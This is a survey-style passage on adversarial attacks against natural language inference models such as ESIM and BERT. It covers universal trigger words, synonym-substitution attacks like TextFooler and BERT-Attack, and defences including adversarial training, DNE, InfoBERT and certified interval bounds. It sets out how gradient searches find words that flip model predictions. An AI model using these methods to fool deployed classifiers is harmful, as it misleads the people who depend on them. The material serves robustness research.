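The encoder takes word order into account but scores only two or three points higher than fastText, so most of the predictive signal seems to come from single words and short phrases.

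To find these words, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information between each word *w* and label *c*:

PMI(*w*, *c*) = log [*p*(*w*, *c*) / (*p*(*w*) · *p*(*c*))].

This measure is zero if the word is equally common with every label. With three equally frequent labels, it reaches its maximum, log 3, when the word occurs with only one of them. They added 100 to the raw counts so that rare words could not top the list by chance.

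In SNLI, "outdoors", "instrument" and "animal" are associated with entailment, "tall", "sad" and "favorite" with neutral, and "nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" with contradiction. Workers probably wrote entailments by replacing words like "dog" with "animal", and neutral sentences by adding an unstated detail. Sleeping contradicts almost any activity, and a cat is a convenient contradiction because many of the photographs show dogs. Length is also informative, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral.

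These results show that the data contain cues, but a model that sees both sentences might not use them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided the test pairs into an easy set, which fastText had labelled correctly without the premise, and a hard set, which it had mislabelled. ESIM scored 92.6% on SNLI's easy pairs and 71.3% on its hard ones. On matched MultiNLI pairs, it scored 86.2% and 59.3%. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap supports this, though hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons, such as ambiguity. ESIM must also make substantial use of the premise, since a model that relied only on the cues fastText used would get every hard pair wrong.

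Attacks on the premise limit how much of BERT's behavior cues in the hypothesis can explain. If BERT labels a pair correctly from the hypothesis alone, changing the premise can't fool it. But Li and colleagues reduced BERT's accuracy on SNLI to 16.1% by editing only premises. BERT can therefore label at most about 16% of the pairs correctly regardless of the premise, far below the 69% that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right. Cues in the hypothesis may still influence BERT's other answers, but they can't determine them.

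Most cue words are also too rare to explain why the attacks succeed. None of the five strongest cue words for any label occurs in more than 8% of the hypotheses with that label, and "nobody", the strongest for contradiction in SNLI, occurs in only 0.1% of the contradictions.

### One word added to every hypothesis

Cue words can still have a drastic effect when an attacker inserts them. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for triggers, which are words that push a model towards a chosen label when placed in front of *any* hypothesis. The search starts with the word "the". It uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement would most increase the probability of the chosen label across a batch of pairs, tries the best candidates and repeats. The attacker needs access to the model's weights only during the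 search. Wallace and colleagues ran the search on ESIM and decomposable attention together.

| Original label | Added word | ESIM, accuracy before and after | Decomposable attention, accuracy before and after | Most common new prediction, decomposable attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | nobody | 89.5%, 0.03% | 89.5%, 0.2% | Contradiction (99.43%) |
| Entailment | sad | 89.5%, 1.5% | 89.5%, 0.5% | Neutral (94.2%) |
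| Entailment | championship | 89.5%, 0.8% | 89.5%, 0.1% | Neutral (98.4%) |
| Neutral | nobody | 84.6%, 0.5% | 79.7%, 8.5% | Contradiction (91.5%) |
| Contradiction | joyously | 86.3%, 73.3% | 84.8%, 70.9% | Contradiction (70.9%) |

The worst-case objection is much weaker here, because one trigger word chosen on the development set makes the models misclassify nearly every entailment example in the test set. The triggers also match artifacts in SNLI. "Nobody" has the highest mutual information with contradiction of any word in the dataset, and most of the other triggers rank in the top few percent for their label. Exceptions include "conspicuous", a trigger for entailment that ranks near the 22nd percentile.

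"Nobody" is the most dramatic example but not the most convincing, because it may change the correct label. Adding it to the hypothesis "A person is outside" gives "Nobody a person is outside." This is ungrammatical, and many readers would take it as a garbled way of saying that nobody is outside, which contradicts the premise. Similarly, "Sad a man is running" may suggest that the man is sad, and if the premise doesn't mention his mood, the correct label is neutral. Wallace and colleagues report no human labels for these pairs.

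Better evidence of shallow reasoning comes from inserting words that were strong cues in the dataset but make no sensible claim when placed before a sentence. SNLI's writers often used "tv" in contradictions. When Wallace and colleagues added it, decomposable attention's accuracy on entailments fell to 1.45%, although "tv a person is outside" is hard to read as a denial that anyone is outside.

The triggers were much less effective on contradictions. Wallace and colleagues suspect this is because the models treat shared words as a sign of entailment, and a fixed trigger can't match the words of every premise. But a model that understood the sentences would also keep most of these answers, since adding "joyously" to a contradictory hypothesis normally doesn't remove the contradiction.

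The trigger results thus show that ESIM and decomposable attention respond strongly to a few words regardless of context. This does not by itself explain TextFooler's success, because TextFooler replaces words with their neighbours in an embedding space and is unlikely to replace "child" with "nobody" or "tv". A more direct test would compare the replacements that fooled a model with those that failed. If cues explain the attack, the successful replacements should have higher mutual information with the label the model switched to.

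### Hypotheses cut to one or two words

Adversarial attacks use small changes to alter a model's prediction, whereas Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, searched for large changes that leave it the same. Their method, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the least important word of the hypothesis as long as the predicted label stays the same. It uses beam search, which follows several promising deletions at once, to find the shortest version.

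"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" applied input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word while the model's prediction stays the same, to BiMPM, a neural model that compares the two sentences word by word and has 85.7% accuracy on SNLI. The hypotheses shrank to an average of 1.5 words. In one pair, the premise describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis is "Two man is dancing on the street." The model predicted contradiction with 98% confidence. When the hypothesis was reduced to "dancing", the model still predicted contradiction with 71% confidence, even though the couple in the premise are dancing.

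To check whether the fragments retained enough information, Feng and colleagues showed crowd workers 200 examples that the model had labelled correctly:

| Label | Human accuracy, full hypothesis | Human accuracy, reduced hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| Neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| Contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% |

People could no longer recognise the entailments, but they still identified most of the contradictions. A fragment such as "sleeping" can contradict a premise about someone running, so the model's answer on a reduced contradiction is sometimes reasonable.

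The short fragments are less surprising given that input reduction searches for words that preserve the label. If a model chose one of the three labels at random for each single word, an eight-word hypothesis would have a 96% chance (1 − (2/3)⁸) of containing at least one word that received the original label. Input reduction is harder than this, because the label must stay the same after each deletion. Still, the average fragment length is weak evidence of whether the model relies on the remaining words when given the whole sentence.

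Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence rather than cues. The model was trained only on complete sentences and cannot reject meaningless ones, so it answers everything confidently. They then trained the model further to be uncertain about the fragments. Its accuracy on normal pairs stayed the same (85.71% before and 85.72% after), while the average fragment grew to 2.2 words. If the model's accuracy on normal pairs had depended on its confident answers to fragments, one would expect some loss.

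### Word overlap

Word overlap, the share of words that the two sentences have in common, is a more plausible explanation for the attacks' success, because replacing a shared word with a synonym reduces the overlap. In SNLI, 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. If the three labels are equally common, a model that labels every such hypothesis an entailment will be right about 96% of the time.

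Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, tested the effect of reducing overlap without changing any of the original words. They examined the errors of a leading MultiNLI model and attributed 29% of them to word overlap and 13% to negation. They then built "stress tests" by adding a phrase that is always true. Because "*H* and true" is logically equivalent to *H*, the correct label stays the same, and the model needs no knowledge of synonyms.

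| Test | Added phrase | InferSent, matched | Best model on these tests, matched | Human agreement with the label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original pairs | None | 70.3% | 73.7% | – |
| Word overlap | "and true is true", after the hypothesis | 50.0% | 58.3% | 91% |
| Negation | "and false is not true", after the hypothesis | 46.8% | 52.4% | Not reported |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" five times, after the premise | 58.7% | 63.7% | 85% |

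The kind of error matters more than the fall in accuracy. False predictions of neutral made up 34.7% of InferSent's errors on the original pairs and 86.3% on the overlap test. As a share of all pairs, they rose from about 10% to 43%, while other errors fell from 19% to 7%. One would expect this pattern from a model that treats shared words as evidence of entailment and predicts neutral when there are too few.

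On the negation test, Naik and colleagues found more false neutrals but no increase in false contradictions, even though "not" is a cue for contradiction. They concluded that the added words did more harm by diluting the word overlap between premise and hypothesis than by introducing a negation. This fits poorly with the effect of "nobody", but the negation in the stress test comes at the end of the sentence, in its own clause, and the models tested were different.

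BERT is also vulnerable to distractions of this kind, though less so. Chien and Kalita reported that BERT-base averaged 74.3% accuracy over all the stress tests, including those for antonyms and spelling errors, compared with 84.2% on ordinary matched pairs.

HANS tests the opposite situation, in which high overlap misleads the model. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, generated its 30,000 sentence pairs from templates, with every word of the hypothesis taken from the premise. Half are entailments. The rest are not, and target three faulty rules of thumb:

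- *Lexical overlap*: a premise entails any sentence made from its words.
- *Subsequence*: it entails any unbroken string of its words.
- *Constituent*: it entails any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause.

The models were trained on MultiNLI, where 2,158 hypotheses made entirely of premise words are entailments and only 261 are not. The table gives accuracy on the HANS pairs that are *not* entailments. HANS has only two labels, so guessing would score 50%.

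| Rule and example of a false entailment | ESIM | BERT-base, McCoy and colleagues | BERT-base, Chien and Kalita | BERT-large, Chien and Kalita |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap: "The doctors visited the lawyer", so "The lawyer visited the doctors" | 1% | 16% | 55% | 83% |
| Subsequence: "The senator near the lawyer danced", so "The lawyer danced" | 2% | 4% | 9% | 31% |
| Constituent: "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist", so "The actor slept" | 1% | 16% | 5% | 45% |

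ESIM and both BERT-base models scored at least 94% on the true entailments. They had evidently learned to answer "entailment" whenever the words matched. Crowd workers also found HANS difficult, scoring 76% overall, but they did about equally well on entailments (75%) and the other pairs (77%), so that rule can't explain their mistakes.

HANS is the best evidence that these models use a surface cue. It is a fixed test, so no search selected the sentences for their effect on a model. Most of its words are ordinary nouns and verbs, such as "doctor" and "visited", and a model doesn't need to know synonyms to tell who visited whom. Missing word knowledge could matter only for some constituent pairs, which depend on words such as "unless" and "probably".

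However, the results vary a lot between BERT models. The two BERT-base models in the table both score about 84% on MultiNLI, but on pairs with a swapped subject and object, one got none right and the other got 73%. Each rule has thousands of pairs, so sampling error can't explain the difference. Ordinary accuracy is evidently a poor guide to how strongly a particular copy of BERT follows the overlap rule, and results from one trained model are weak evidence about the others.

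If models rely on word overlap, the typical error under word-level attack should be a change from entailment to neutral, because a synonym in the hypothesis removes a match. In published examples, BERT made this change when "fractions" replaced "portions", and again when a stray letter produced "peopleg". But when "racer" replaced "runner", the model under attack switched from entailment to contradiction. Overlap also explains attacks on contradictions less well, since models do not need many shared words to predict contradiction. A count of the old and new labels over all successful attacks would help settle the question, but neither Jin and colleagues nor Li and colleagues published one.

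### Attacks on important and unimportant words

Both groups did test whether it matters which words an attack replaces first.

| Attack on BERT | Words attacked first | Accuracy after the attack | Words changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler, SNLI | Most important | 4.0% | 18.5% |
| TextFooler, SNLI | Random | 59.2% | 18.5% |
| BERT-Attack, MultiNLI matched | Most important | 7.9% | 8.8% |
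| BERT-Attack, MultiNLI matched | Random | 20.2% | 12.2% |
| BERT-Attack, MultiNLI matched | Least important | 27.2% | 15.0% |

The TextFooler results suggest that BERT's answer depends on a few words. When the attack replaced randomly selected words, BERT mislabelled about 34% of the pairs it had previously labelled correctly. As a rough model, if a hypothesis had four replaceable words, only one of them decisive, and the attack changed one and a half on average, it would change the decisive word about 37% of the time, which is close to the observed rate.

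Relying on a few decisive words is not a sign of shallow reasoning, though, since people also label "The child is at the beach" mainly by the word "beach". Shallow reasoning would show in a model relying on the wrong words. Feng and colleagues observe that the words whose removal most reduces a model's confidence usually look reasonable to people, which if anything is evidence against shallow reasoning.

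The BERT-Attack results are hard to reconcile with the idea that BERT's predictions depend on a few decisive words of any kind. The attack fooled BERT on 68% of the pairs the model had labelled correctly, even when it started with the words that seemed to matter least. If those words had little influence, most predictions should have stayed the same.

Several features of the experiment may explain this. The number of changes was not fixed, and the attack on the least important words changed almost twice as large a share of the sentence as the standard attack. BERT-Attack also keeps a replacement only if it lowers confidence in the correct label, so a search that begins with unimportant words can skip several of them and then reach a decisive one. Li and colleagues do not report how far down the list of words the search could go. It is also unclear whether they edited the premise or the hypothesis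 in these runs. They list 7.9%, the accuracy for edited hypotheses, beside a similarity score of 0.68, which matches their attack on premises.

The ranking may be unreliable because it measures the effect of removing each word from the original sentence, and that effect can change when another word changes. In a reading-comprehension example from Feng and colleagues, deleting one other word from the question moved "advertisement" from most important to least important. A low-ranked word may therefore become decisive after the first replacement.

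BERT-Attack's replacements are often not synonyms, and replacing an apparently unimportant word with an unrelated one can change the sentence's meaning. A cleaner experiment would allow the same number of changes in every condition, bar the attack from changing the top-ranked words, and have people check whether the labels still hold.

### Whether current language models use such cues

General-purpose language models prompted with an instruction seem to depend less on the annotators' habits than classifiers trained on SNLI or MultiNLI. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, some of these models did much worse on MultiNLI than on new pairs in the same style. If they relied on habits peculiar to MultiNLI, we would expect them to do better on it than on the new pairs.

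Other cues persist. Cheng and colleagues found that models favor entailment when the hypothesis has a more common verb than the premise. Fine-tuning strengthened this preference, so models can still learn a shortcut from inference data even when they already encode a great deal about words. The preference might also help attacks on entailments succeed, because replacing a common word in the hypothesis with a rarer synonym would make a model less likely to predict entailment. Cheng and colleagues did not test this on adversarial examples.

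### An experiment to separate cues from missing word knowledge

In the lecture slides *Adversarial testing*, Potts (2020) asks whether the model or its training dataset is at fault when a system fails such a test. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of weaknesses in NLI data and models, describes one way to find out, which is to train the model further on a small part of the test. Chien and Kalita explain how to interpret the result. If the model still fails, its design or training method is probably to blame. If it now passes and keeps its ordinary accuracy, the original training data lacked the necessary examples. If it passes but does worse on ordinary pairs, the test probably has artifacts of its own.

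By this standard, the data is largely responsible for the failures on HANS. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MultiNLI, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%, with no loss on ordinary pairs. But this method can't show whether a model failed because it relied on a cue or because it lacked word knowledge, since extra examples may fix either problem. The improvement may also be very narrow. After Naik and colleagues trained a simple LSTM model on pairs ending in "and false is not true", it scored 68.9% on pairs with that ending but only 49.0% on pairs ending in "green is not red".

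A better experiment would vary word overlap and word knowledge separately. It would first need to establish which synonyms a model has learned, using hypotheses that overlap equally with the premise. For example, the premise "A man is sitting on a couch" could be paired with two hypotheses, one replacing "couch" with "sofa" and the other replacing it with "table". Both share the same words with the premise, so a model that labels the first as entailment and the second as contradiction must be using what it has learned about the words. Repeating the test in several sentences would guard against labels that are correct by chance.

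The researchers would then make four kinds of change to ordinary entailed pairs in which the two sentences share a word. They would have people check the new labels, and would test every model on the same sentences.

| Change | Prediction if overlap causes the errors | Prediction if missing word knowledge causes them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synonym the model knows, in the hypothesis only | Many errors | Few errors |
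| Synonym the model does not know, in the hypothesis only | Many errors | Many errors |
| The same new word in both sentences | Few errors | Few errors |
| Irrelevant true phrase added to the hypothesis | Many errors | Few errors |

Existing results cover part of this table. InferSent lost 20 points when Naik and colleagues added an irrelevant phrase, which suggests that it relied on word overlap. When Zgreabăn and colleagues put the same new word in both sentences, models made few new errors, as both explanations predict. The most informative case would be synonyms that a model has been shown to know, but no published attack on SNLI or MultiNLI appears to have separated them from the rest.

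## Whether training can make the models robust

The obvious defence is adversarial training, in which a developer attacks the training sentences, keeps their original labels, and trains the model on both the original and altered sentences. Published results range from no benefit to a large drop in one attack's success rate. Models gain most when the test attack draws on the same replacement words as the training did.

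### Adding adversarial examples to the training data

TextFooler's designers added the altered SNLI training pairs that had fooled BERT to the training set and retrained BERT from scratch. A fresh TextFooler attack reduced the new model's accuracy to 8.3%, compared with 4.0% for the old one, and had to change slightly more words (20.1% instead of 18.5%). BERT-Attack's designers saw a bigger improvement on matched MultiNLI pairs, where further training on altered examples raised BERT's after-attack accuracy from 7.9% to 23.1% and lowered its ordinary accuracy only from 85.1% to 84.6%. The attack still fooled the new model on 73% of the pairs the model had labelled correctly, down from 91%.

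Two studies of film reviews found no gain in robustness from training on adversarial examples. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 altered reviews to a training set of 25,000. The retrained model classified nearly all of the added reviews correctly, but it was no more robust on the test set. The TFAdjusted study used far more adversarial examples, adding 7,382 from TextFooler to about 9,600 short reviews. Five models trained from different random starting points showed no significant change in robustness.

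The TextFooler paper had reported an improvement from 11.5% to 18.7% on the same short reviews. The later study found that robustness varied considerably between training runs, and suggested that the earlier study had trained only one model of each kind and seen an increase by chance. The 4.3-point improvement on SNLI may also be due to variation between runs. It exceeds the sampling error for 1,000 test pairs, about two points, but that error doesn't include variation between runs.

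Training on a fixed set of adversarial examples helps so little partly because a text can be changed in so many ways. Yoo and Qi (2021) point out in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* that a text with *N* replaceable words and *M* substitutes for each has (*M* + 1)*ᴺ* − 1 altered versions. For four words with eight substitutes each, that is 6,560. Each added example trains the model on only one of these versions, and the next attack can search the others for errors that the new model makes.

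Training may also improve a model's average accuracy on altered sentences without protecting it from an attack that searches for one it mislabels. If an attack tries 60 independent variants, raising the model's accuracy on each from 95% to 98% increases its chance of labelling all of them correctly from 5% to only about 30%.

### Generating new attacks during training

Yoo and Qi's method, A2T ("Attacking to Training"), generates new adversarial examples as the model changes. The model first trains for one epoch (one pass through the data) on ordinary examples. Before each of the next three epochs, A2T attacks the current version of the model until it has generated new adversarial examples equal in number to 20% of the training set. The model then trains on these and the original data.

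Running TextFooler this often would be slow, so A2T uses a faster attack. It ranks words by how strongly the model's error responds to small changes in each word's vector, rather than by deleting each word in turn. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network for the whole sentence. A2T also checks sentence similarity with a smaller encoder. On 1,000 film reviews, the attack took about a third as long as TextFooler.

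A2T takes its replacement words from the counter-fitted embeddings. Yoo and Qi also tested a version that takes them from BERT's predictions, as BERT-Attack does. The table shows how often six attacks succeeded against BERT on SNLI after each kind of training.

| Attack used in the test | Normal training | A2T, embeddings | A2T, BERT's suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A2T, embeddings | 53.3% | 15.6% | 47.2% |
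| A2T, BERT's suggestions | 77.9% | 76.7% | 37.1% |
| BAE | 76.7% | 75.9% | 60.9% |
| SememePSO | 92.1% | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| TextFooler | 97.5% | 92.2% | 94.1% |
| PWWS | 98.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |

Training with each version of A2T protects well against that version's own attack but poorly against most others. Training with BERT's suggestions also gives some protection against BAE, which takes its replacements from BERT too. TextFooler uses the same embeddings as the first version of A2T, but its looser limits allow many words that A2T never used in training.

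Some of TextFooler's replacements change the correct label, and a good model should then change its answer, so the failure against TextFooler is less serious than it looks. Yoo and Qi's own attack limits changes in meaning more strictly, so the fall from 53.3% to 15.6% is probably a better measure of robustness to valid changes than the small fall under TextFooler.

Their results also show that adversarial examples made against another model are much easier to withstand than a new search. On SNLI, the A2T-trained model correctly labelled 42.0% of the TextFooler examples that had fooled the normal model. When TextFooler searched for new examples against the A2T-trained model, the model kept the right label on only 7.8% of pairs.

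### Training on mixtures of synonyms

Another approach is to train the model on the whole region around a word and its synonyms. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues do this in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020). Their method, DNE, replaces each word's vector with a random mixture of the vectors of the word and its synonyms:

*v* = *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *βₘxₘ*,

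where the weights *β* are never negative and sum to one. For "child", a mixture might be 70% "child", 20% "kid" and 10% "youngster". The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing random proportions. Its settings determine whether most mixtures lie close to a single word or near the average of them all.

DNE's training also prepares the model for words an attacker has already replaced. If "child" has become "kid", the model receives only "kid" and mixes it with synonyms of "kid", which may not be synonyms of "child". Training therefore also includes the synonyms of each synonym, with lower weights. In addition, it uses the model's gradients to adjust the mixing weights towards the mixture that causes the largest error, and trains the model on the mixtures found along the way. To classify a sentence, the finished model draws 16 random mixtures and combines the predictions,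 giving confident ones more weight.

Zhou and colleagues tested three models on SNLI. They removed the genetic attack's language-model filter, which makes the attack stronger, and compared DNE with a form of adversarial training.

| Model | Training | No attack | PWWS | Genetic attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bag-of-words | Normal | 80.4% | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| Bag-of-words | Adversarial | 80.4% | 67.9% | 59.5% |
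| Bag-of-words | DNE | 79.8% | 76.3% | 71.5% |
| Decomposable attention | Normal | 81.9% | 20.5% | 6.7% |
| Decomposable attention | Adversarial | 81.9% | 71.7% | 65.2% |
| Decomposable attention | DNE | 80.2% | 77.4% | 74.6% |
| BERT | Normal | 90.5% | 42.6% | 19.9% |
| BERT | Adversarial | 89.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| BERT | DNE | 89.3% | 71.7% | 61.6% |

These gains are far larger than those in the TextFooler paper, but the test is also easier, because the genetic attack chooses among the eight nearest neighbours of each word and DNE trains on those same neighbours. For BERT, adversarial training of any kind produces most of the gain, since DNE's further lead of 3.4 points under the genetic attack is within the margin of error for 1,000 pairs.

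BERT is the most accurate of the three models before an attack but the least robust after DNE training. Under the genetic attack, decomposable attention beats BERT by 13 points. Zhou and colleagues don't explain this. Decomposable attention compares individual words and ignores their order, so protecting each word's neighbourhood may protect most of the information the model uses. In BERT, however, a changed word affects the vectors of all the other words in every layer.

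Randomly replacing whole words is much less effective than mixing vectors. When Zhou and colleagues replaced each word with a random synonym, both in training and when classifying, BERT's accuracy was 72.7% under PWWS but only 27.0% under the genetic attack. In tests on film reviews, removing the synonyms of synonyms weakened DNE the most, lowering its accuracy under the genetic attack by 45 points.

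### InfoBERT

In *InfoBERT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried to make the model rely less on easily disturbed words by adding two terms to the training objective. Both terms are based on mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first penalises the information that each word's internal vector carries about the exact word, so that the model keeps mainly what it needs to predict the label. The second strengthens the link between the vector for the whole sentence pair and selected words. InfoBERT selects these words by measuring how strongly the model's error reacts to a small change in each word's vector. It leaves out the most sensitive words, which an attacker could exploit, and the least sensitive, which are often uninformative words such as "the".

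The researchers ran TextFooler against ordinary BERT-large and RoBERTa-large models, using 1,000 pairs each from SNLI and MultiNLI, then tested differently trained models on the resulting sentences. FreeLB, in the table, is a form of adversarial training that makes small changes to word vectors.

| BERT-large, trained with | SNLI, no attack | SNLI examples made against BERT | SNLI examples made against RoBERTa | MultiNLI (matched) examples made against BERT | MultiNLI (matched) examples made against RoBERTa |
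| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal training | 91.3% | 0.0% | 44.9% | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| InfoBERT | 91.7% | 36.7% | 45.4% | 43.5% | 57.2% |
| FreeLB | 92.4% | 46.6% | 50.5% | 60.0% | 64.0% |
| InfoBERT and FreeLB | 92.2% | 50.8% | 52.6% | 61.3% | 65.6% |

The rise from 0.0% to 36.7% on SNLI is weak evidence that the defence works. The normal BERT model scores zero because TextFooler selected the sentences to fool it, so almost any other model would do better. An ordinary RoBERTa model with no defence scored 56.6% on the same sentences.

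The examples made against RoBERTa allow a fairer comparison, because TextFooler didn't select them against any of the BERT models. InfoBERT alone raises accuracy on these examples by only 0.5 points for SNLI and 0.2 for MultiNLI. FreeLB raises it by 5.6 and 7.0 points, and combining the two methods adds about two more. These are improvements on a fixed set of examples. The scores are not after-attack accuracies, because Wang and colleagues did not run a new TextFooler search against the defended models.

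InfoBERT also helped a little on Adversarial NLI, a collection of pairs that people wrote to fool BERT and RoBERTa. For models trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI, it raised BERT-large's accuracy from 26.5% to 28.7% and RoBERTa-large's from 33.2% to 36.2%. These scores are still close to the 33% expected from guessing among three labels.

### Certified accuracy

A model that survives every attack tried so far might still fail against a better search. Certified accuracy removes this uncertainty for a fixed list of substitutions. It is the share of pairs for which a proof shows that the model's prediction is correct and stays correct under every allowed combination of substitutions. A hypothesis with four replaceable words and eight substitutes for each has 9⁴ = 6,561 versions, since each word can also stay unchanged. A computer could check all of these, but longer texts have too many versions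 to check. The median for film reviews in one standard dataset is 10³¹.

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, calculated limits on the model's output for all the sentences at once, which avoided checking each one. The following example uses invented numbers to show how their technique, interval bound propagation, works.

1. Take the vectors of a word and its substitutes, and record the lowest and highest value in each position. If the vectors are (1.0, 0.2) for "child", (0.9, 0.4) for "kid" and (0.7, 0.3) for "youngster", the first value *a* lies between 0.7 and 1.0, and the second value *b* between 0.2 and 0.4.
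2. Calculate the limits for the next step of the network. If that step is 2*a* − 3*b* + 0.5, the lowest possible result combines the lowest *a* with the highest *b*, which gives 0.7. The highest result is 1.9.
3. Continue through every layer. For a product of two uncertain values, try the four combinations of their limits. An attention weight is highest when the word's own score is at its upper limit and all the competing scores are at their lower limits.
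4. Compare the labels' final scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for each of the others, the prediction is certified.

These limits always contain the true values but are often too wide. In the example, the three words give 1.9, 1.1 and 1.0, so the true minimum is 1.0, not 0.7. The limit of 0.7 comes from the point (0.7, 0.4), which is not the vector of any of the three words. Such gaps can grow from layer to layer, so failing to certify a prediction doesn't prove that an attack exists.

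Jia and colleagues therefore trained their models to tighten the limits. The training minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary error and the upper limit on the error over all allowed substitutions. It starts with very narrow intervals around the original words and gradually widens them to full size.

The evaluation covered two models on all 9,824 SNLI test pairs and allowed changes only to the hypothesis. Worst-case accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under the genetic attack.

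| Training | Bag-of-words, attacked | Bag-of-words, certified | Decomposable attention, attacked | Decomposable attention, certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 40.5% | 2.3% | 40.3% | 1.4% |
| With four random variants per example | 68.5% | 7.7% | 70.8% | 1.4% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 72.7% | 73.7% | 72.4% |

The worst-case accuracy of the bag-of-words model trained with interval bounds is thus between 72.7% and 75.0%. For decomposable attention trained on random variants, it could be anywhere from 1.4% to 70.8%.

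Training on random variants did nearly as well as training with interval bounds under the attack itself, probably because hypotheses are short and Jia and colleagues' rules allowed few replacements. On film reviews, where an attacker can combine many changes, the best model trained on random variants scored 35.2% under attack, compared with 75.0% for the best model trained with interval bounds.

The certified 72.7% is not comparable with BERT's 4.0% under TextFooler. Jia and colleagues allowed at most eight neighbours per word, rejected those that a language model scored as implausible in the original sentence, and did not let the attacker replace a word twice. Even normally trained models kept about 40% accuracy under these limits.

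Interval bounds were also hard to apply to larger models. Zhou and colleagues gave no interval-bound result for BERT because in 2020 it was unclear whether the method could handle that model.

### Growth bounds

Two newer methods limit how quickly a model's output can change as its input changes. The two studies tested them on film reviews and Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions sorted into ten topics, but not on NLI.

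Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, calculate a growth bound matrix *M*. Each entry *M*(*i*, *j*) is an upper limit on how fast output *i* can change as input value *j* changes. If a substitution changes each input value *j* by *δ*(*j*), output *i* can change by at most

Σⱼ *M*(*i*, *j*) · |*δ*(*j*)|.

Training adds the sum of all the entries to the error that the model minimises, so the model learns to react less to changes in its input. On film reviews, a convolutional network trained this way scored 76.6% under the genetic attack, compared with 76.0% for one trained with interval bounds. Its accuracy without an attack was much higher, at 90.2% compared with 81.7%.

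A year later, in *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) added limits on second derivatives, which describe how the model's sensitivity changes. Their formula for the largest possible change in an output is the sum above plus a second term that is never negative, so for the same matrix *M* the new limit is never tighter than the old one. Any benefit has to come from how the new limit affects training.

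Bouri and colleagues' score of 90.7% under one attack on Yahoo! Answers doesn't seem comparable to the 67.3% they report for the 2025 method. The new score covers only the 63.3% of questions that the model classified correctly before the attack, so it amounts to about 57% of all questions. The older score is identical to the one in the 2025 study, which drew its test questions at random and mentions no such exclusion. If the older score covers all questions, the new method did worse.

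Both studies call such scores certified accuracy, but the scores come from running attacks, so they are upper limits on worst-case accuracy, unlike the lower limits that Jia and colleagues proved.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Most of these defences reduce accuracy on unaltered SNLI pairs, though some by very little.

| Defence | Model | Normal training | With the defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
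| A2T, embeddings | BERT | 90.3% | 90.2% |
| A2T, BERT's suggestions | BERT | 90.3% | 87.9% |
| DNE | BERT | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| DNE | Decomposable attention | 81.9% | 80.2% |
| Interval bounds (Jia and colleagues) | Bag-of-words | 83% | 79% |
| Interval bounds (Zhou and colleagues) | Decomposable attention | 81.9% | 77.3% |

Whether the added robustness justifies the loss of accuracy on ordinary pairs depends on how often attacks occur. With DNE, BERT loses 1.2 points on ordinary pairs and gains 41.7 under the genetic attack, so its overall accuracy improves if more than about 3% of inputs are attacks of that kind. Interval bounds are much harder to justify because using them also means giving up BERT. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, decomposable attention with interval bounds scored 77.3% on ordinary pairs and 70.5% under attack, against 89.3% and 61.6% for BERT with DNE. The interval-bound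 model is more accurate overall only if attacks make up more than about 57% of inputs.

### Dependence on the list of synonyms

A certificate covers only the substitutions on its list. If the list for "child" contains "kid" but not "youngster", a certified model may still fail on "youngster". DNE has the same weakness. In its designers' tests on film reviews, the defended models kept 76% to 82% accuracy under attack. Bouri and Saoud list 28.0% accuracy for a BERT model with DNE on film reviews under TextFooler, whose default settings allow many more replacements. The models differ, so the extra replacements may not explain the whole gap.

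Making the list of replacements longer creates the opposite problem. Jia and colleagues considered treating all neighbouring words as identical, which would automatically make a model robust. But linking each word to its neighbours, then to their neighbours and so on, would have put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Another 24,389 words had no neighbours, so a certificate does not cover replacements for them.

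### Models that ignore changes of meaning

For NLI, even a short list of close neighbours can include a word that changes the correct label. Suppose the list includes "girl" as a substitute for "kid". To be certified on the pair about the kid with the red hat, a model has to predict entailment for both "a kid is running" and "a girl is running". The second prediction would be wrong, but the pair would still count towards certified accuracy.

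Adversarial training can teach models the same mistake, because it gives altered sentences their original labels whether or not those labels are still correct. This may be why A2T reduced ordinary accuracy more when it used BERT's suggestions than when it used the embeddings. Yoo and Qi consider BERT's suggestions the poorer source of adversarial examples.

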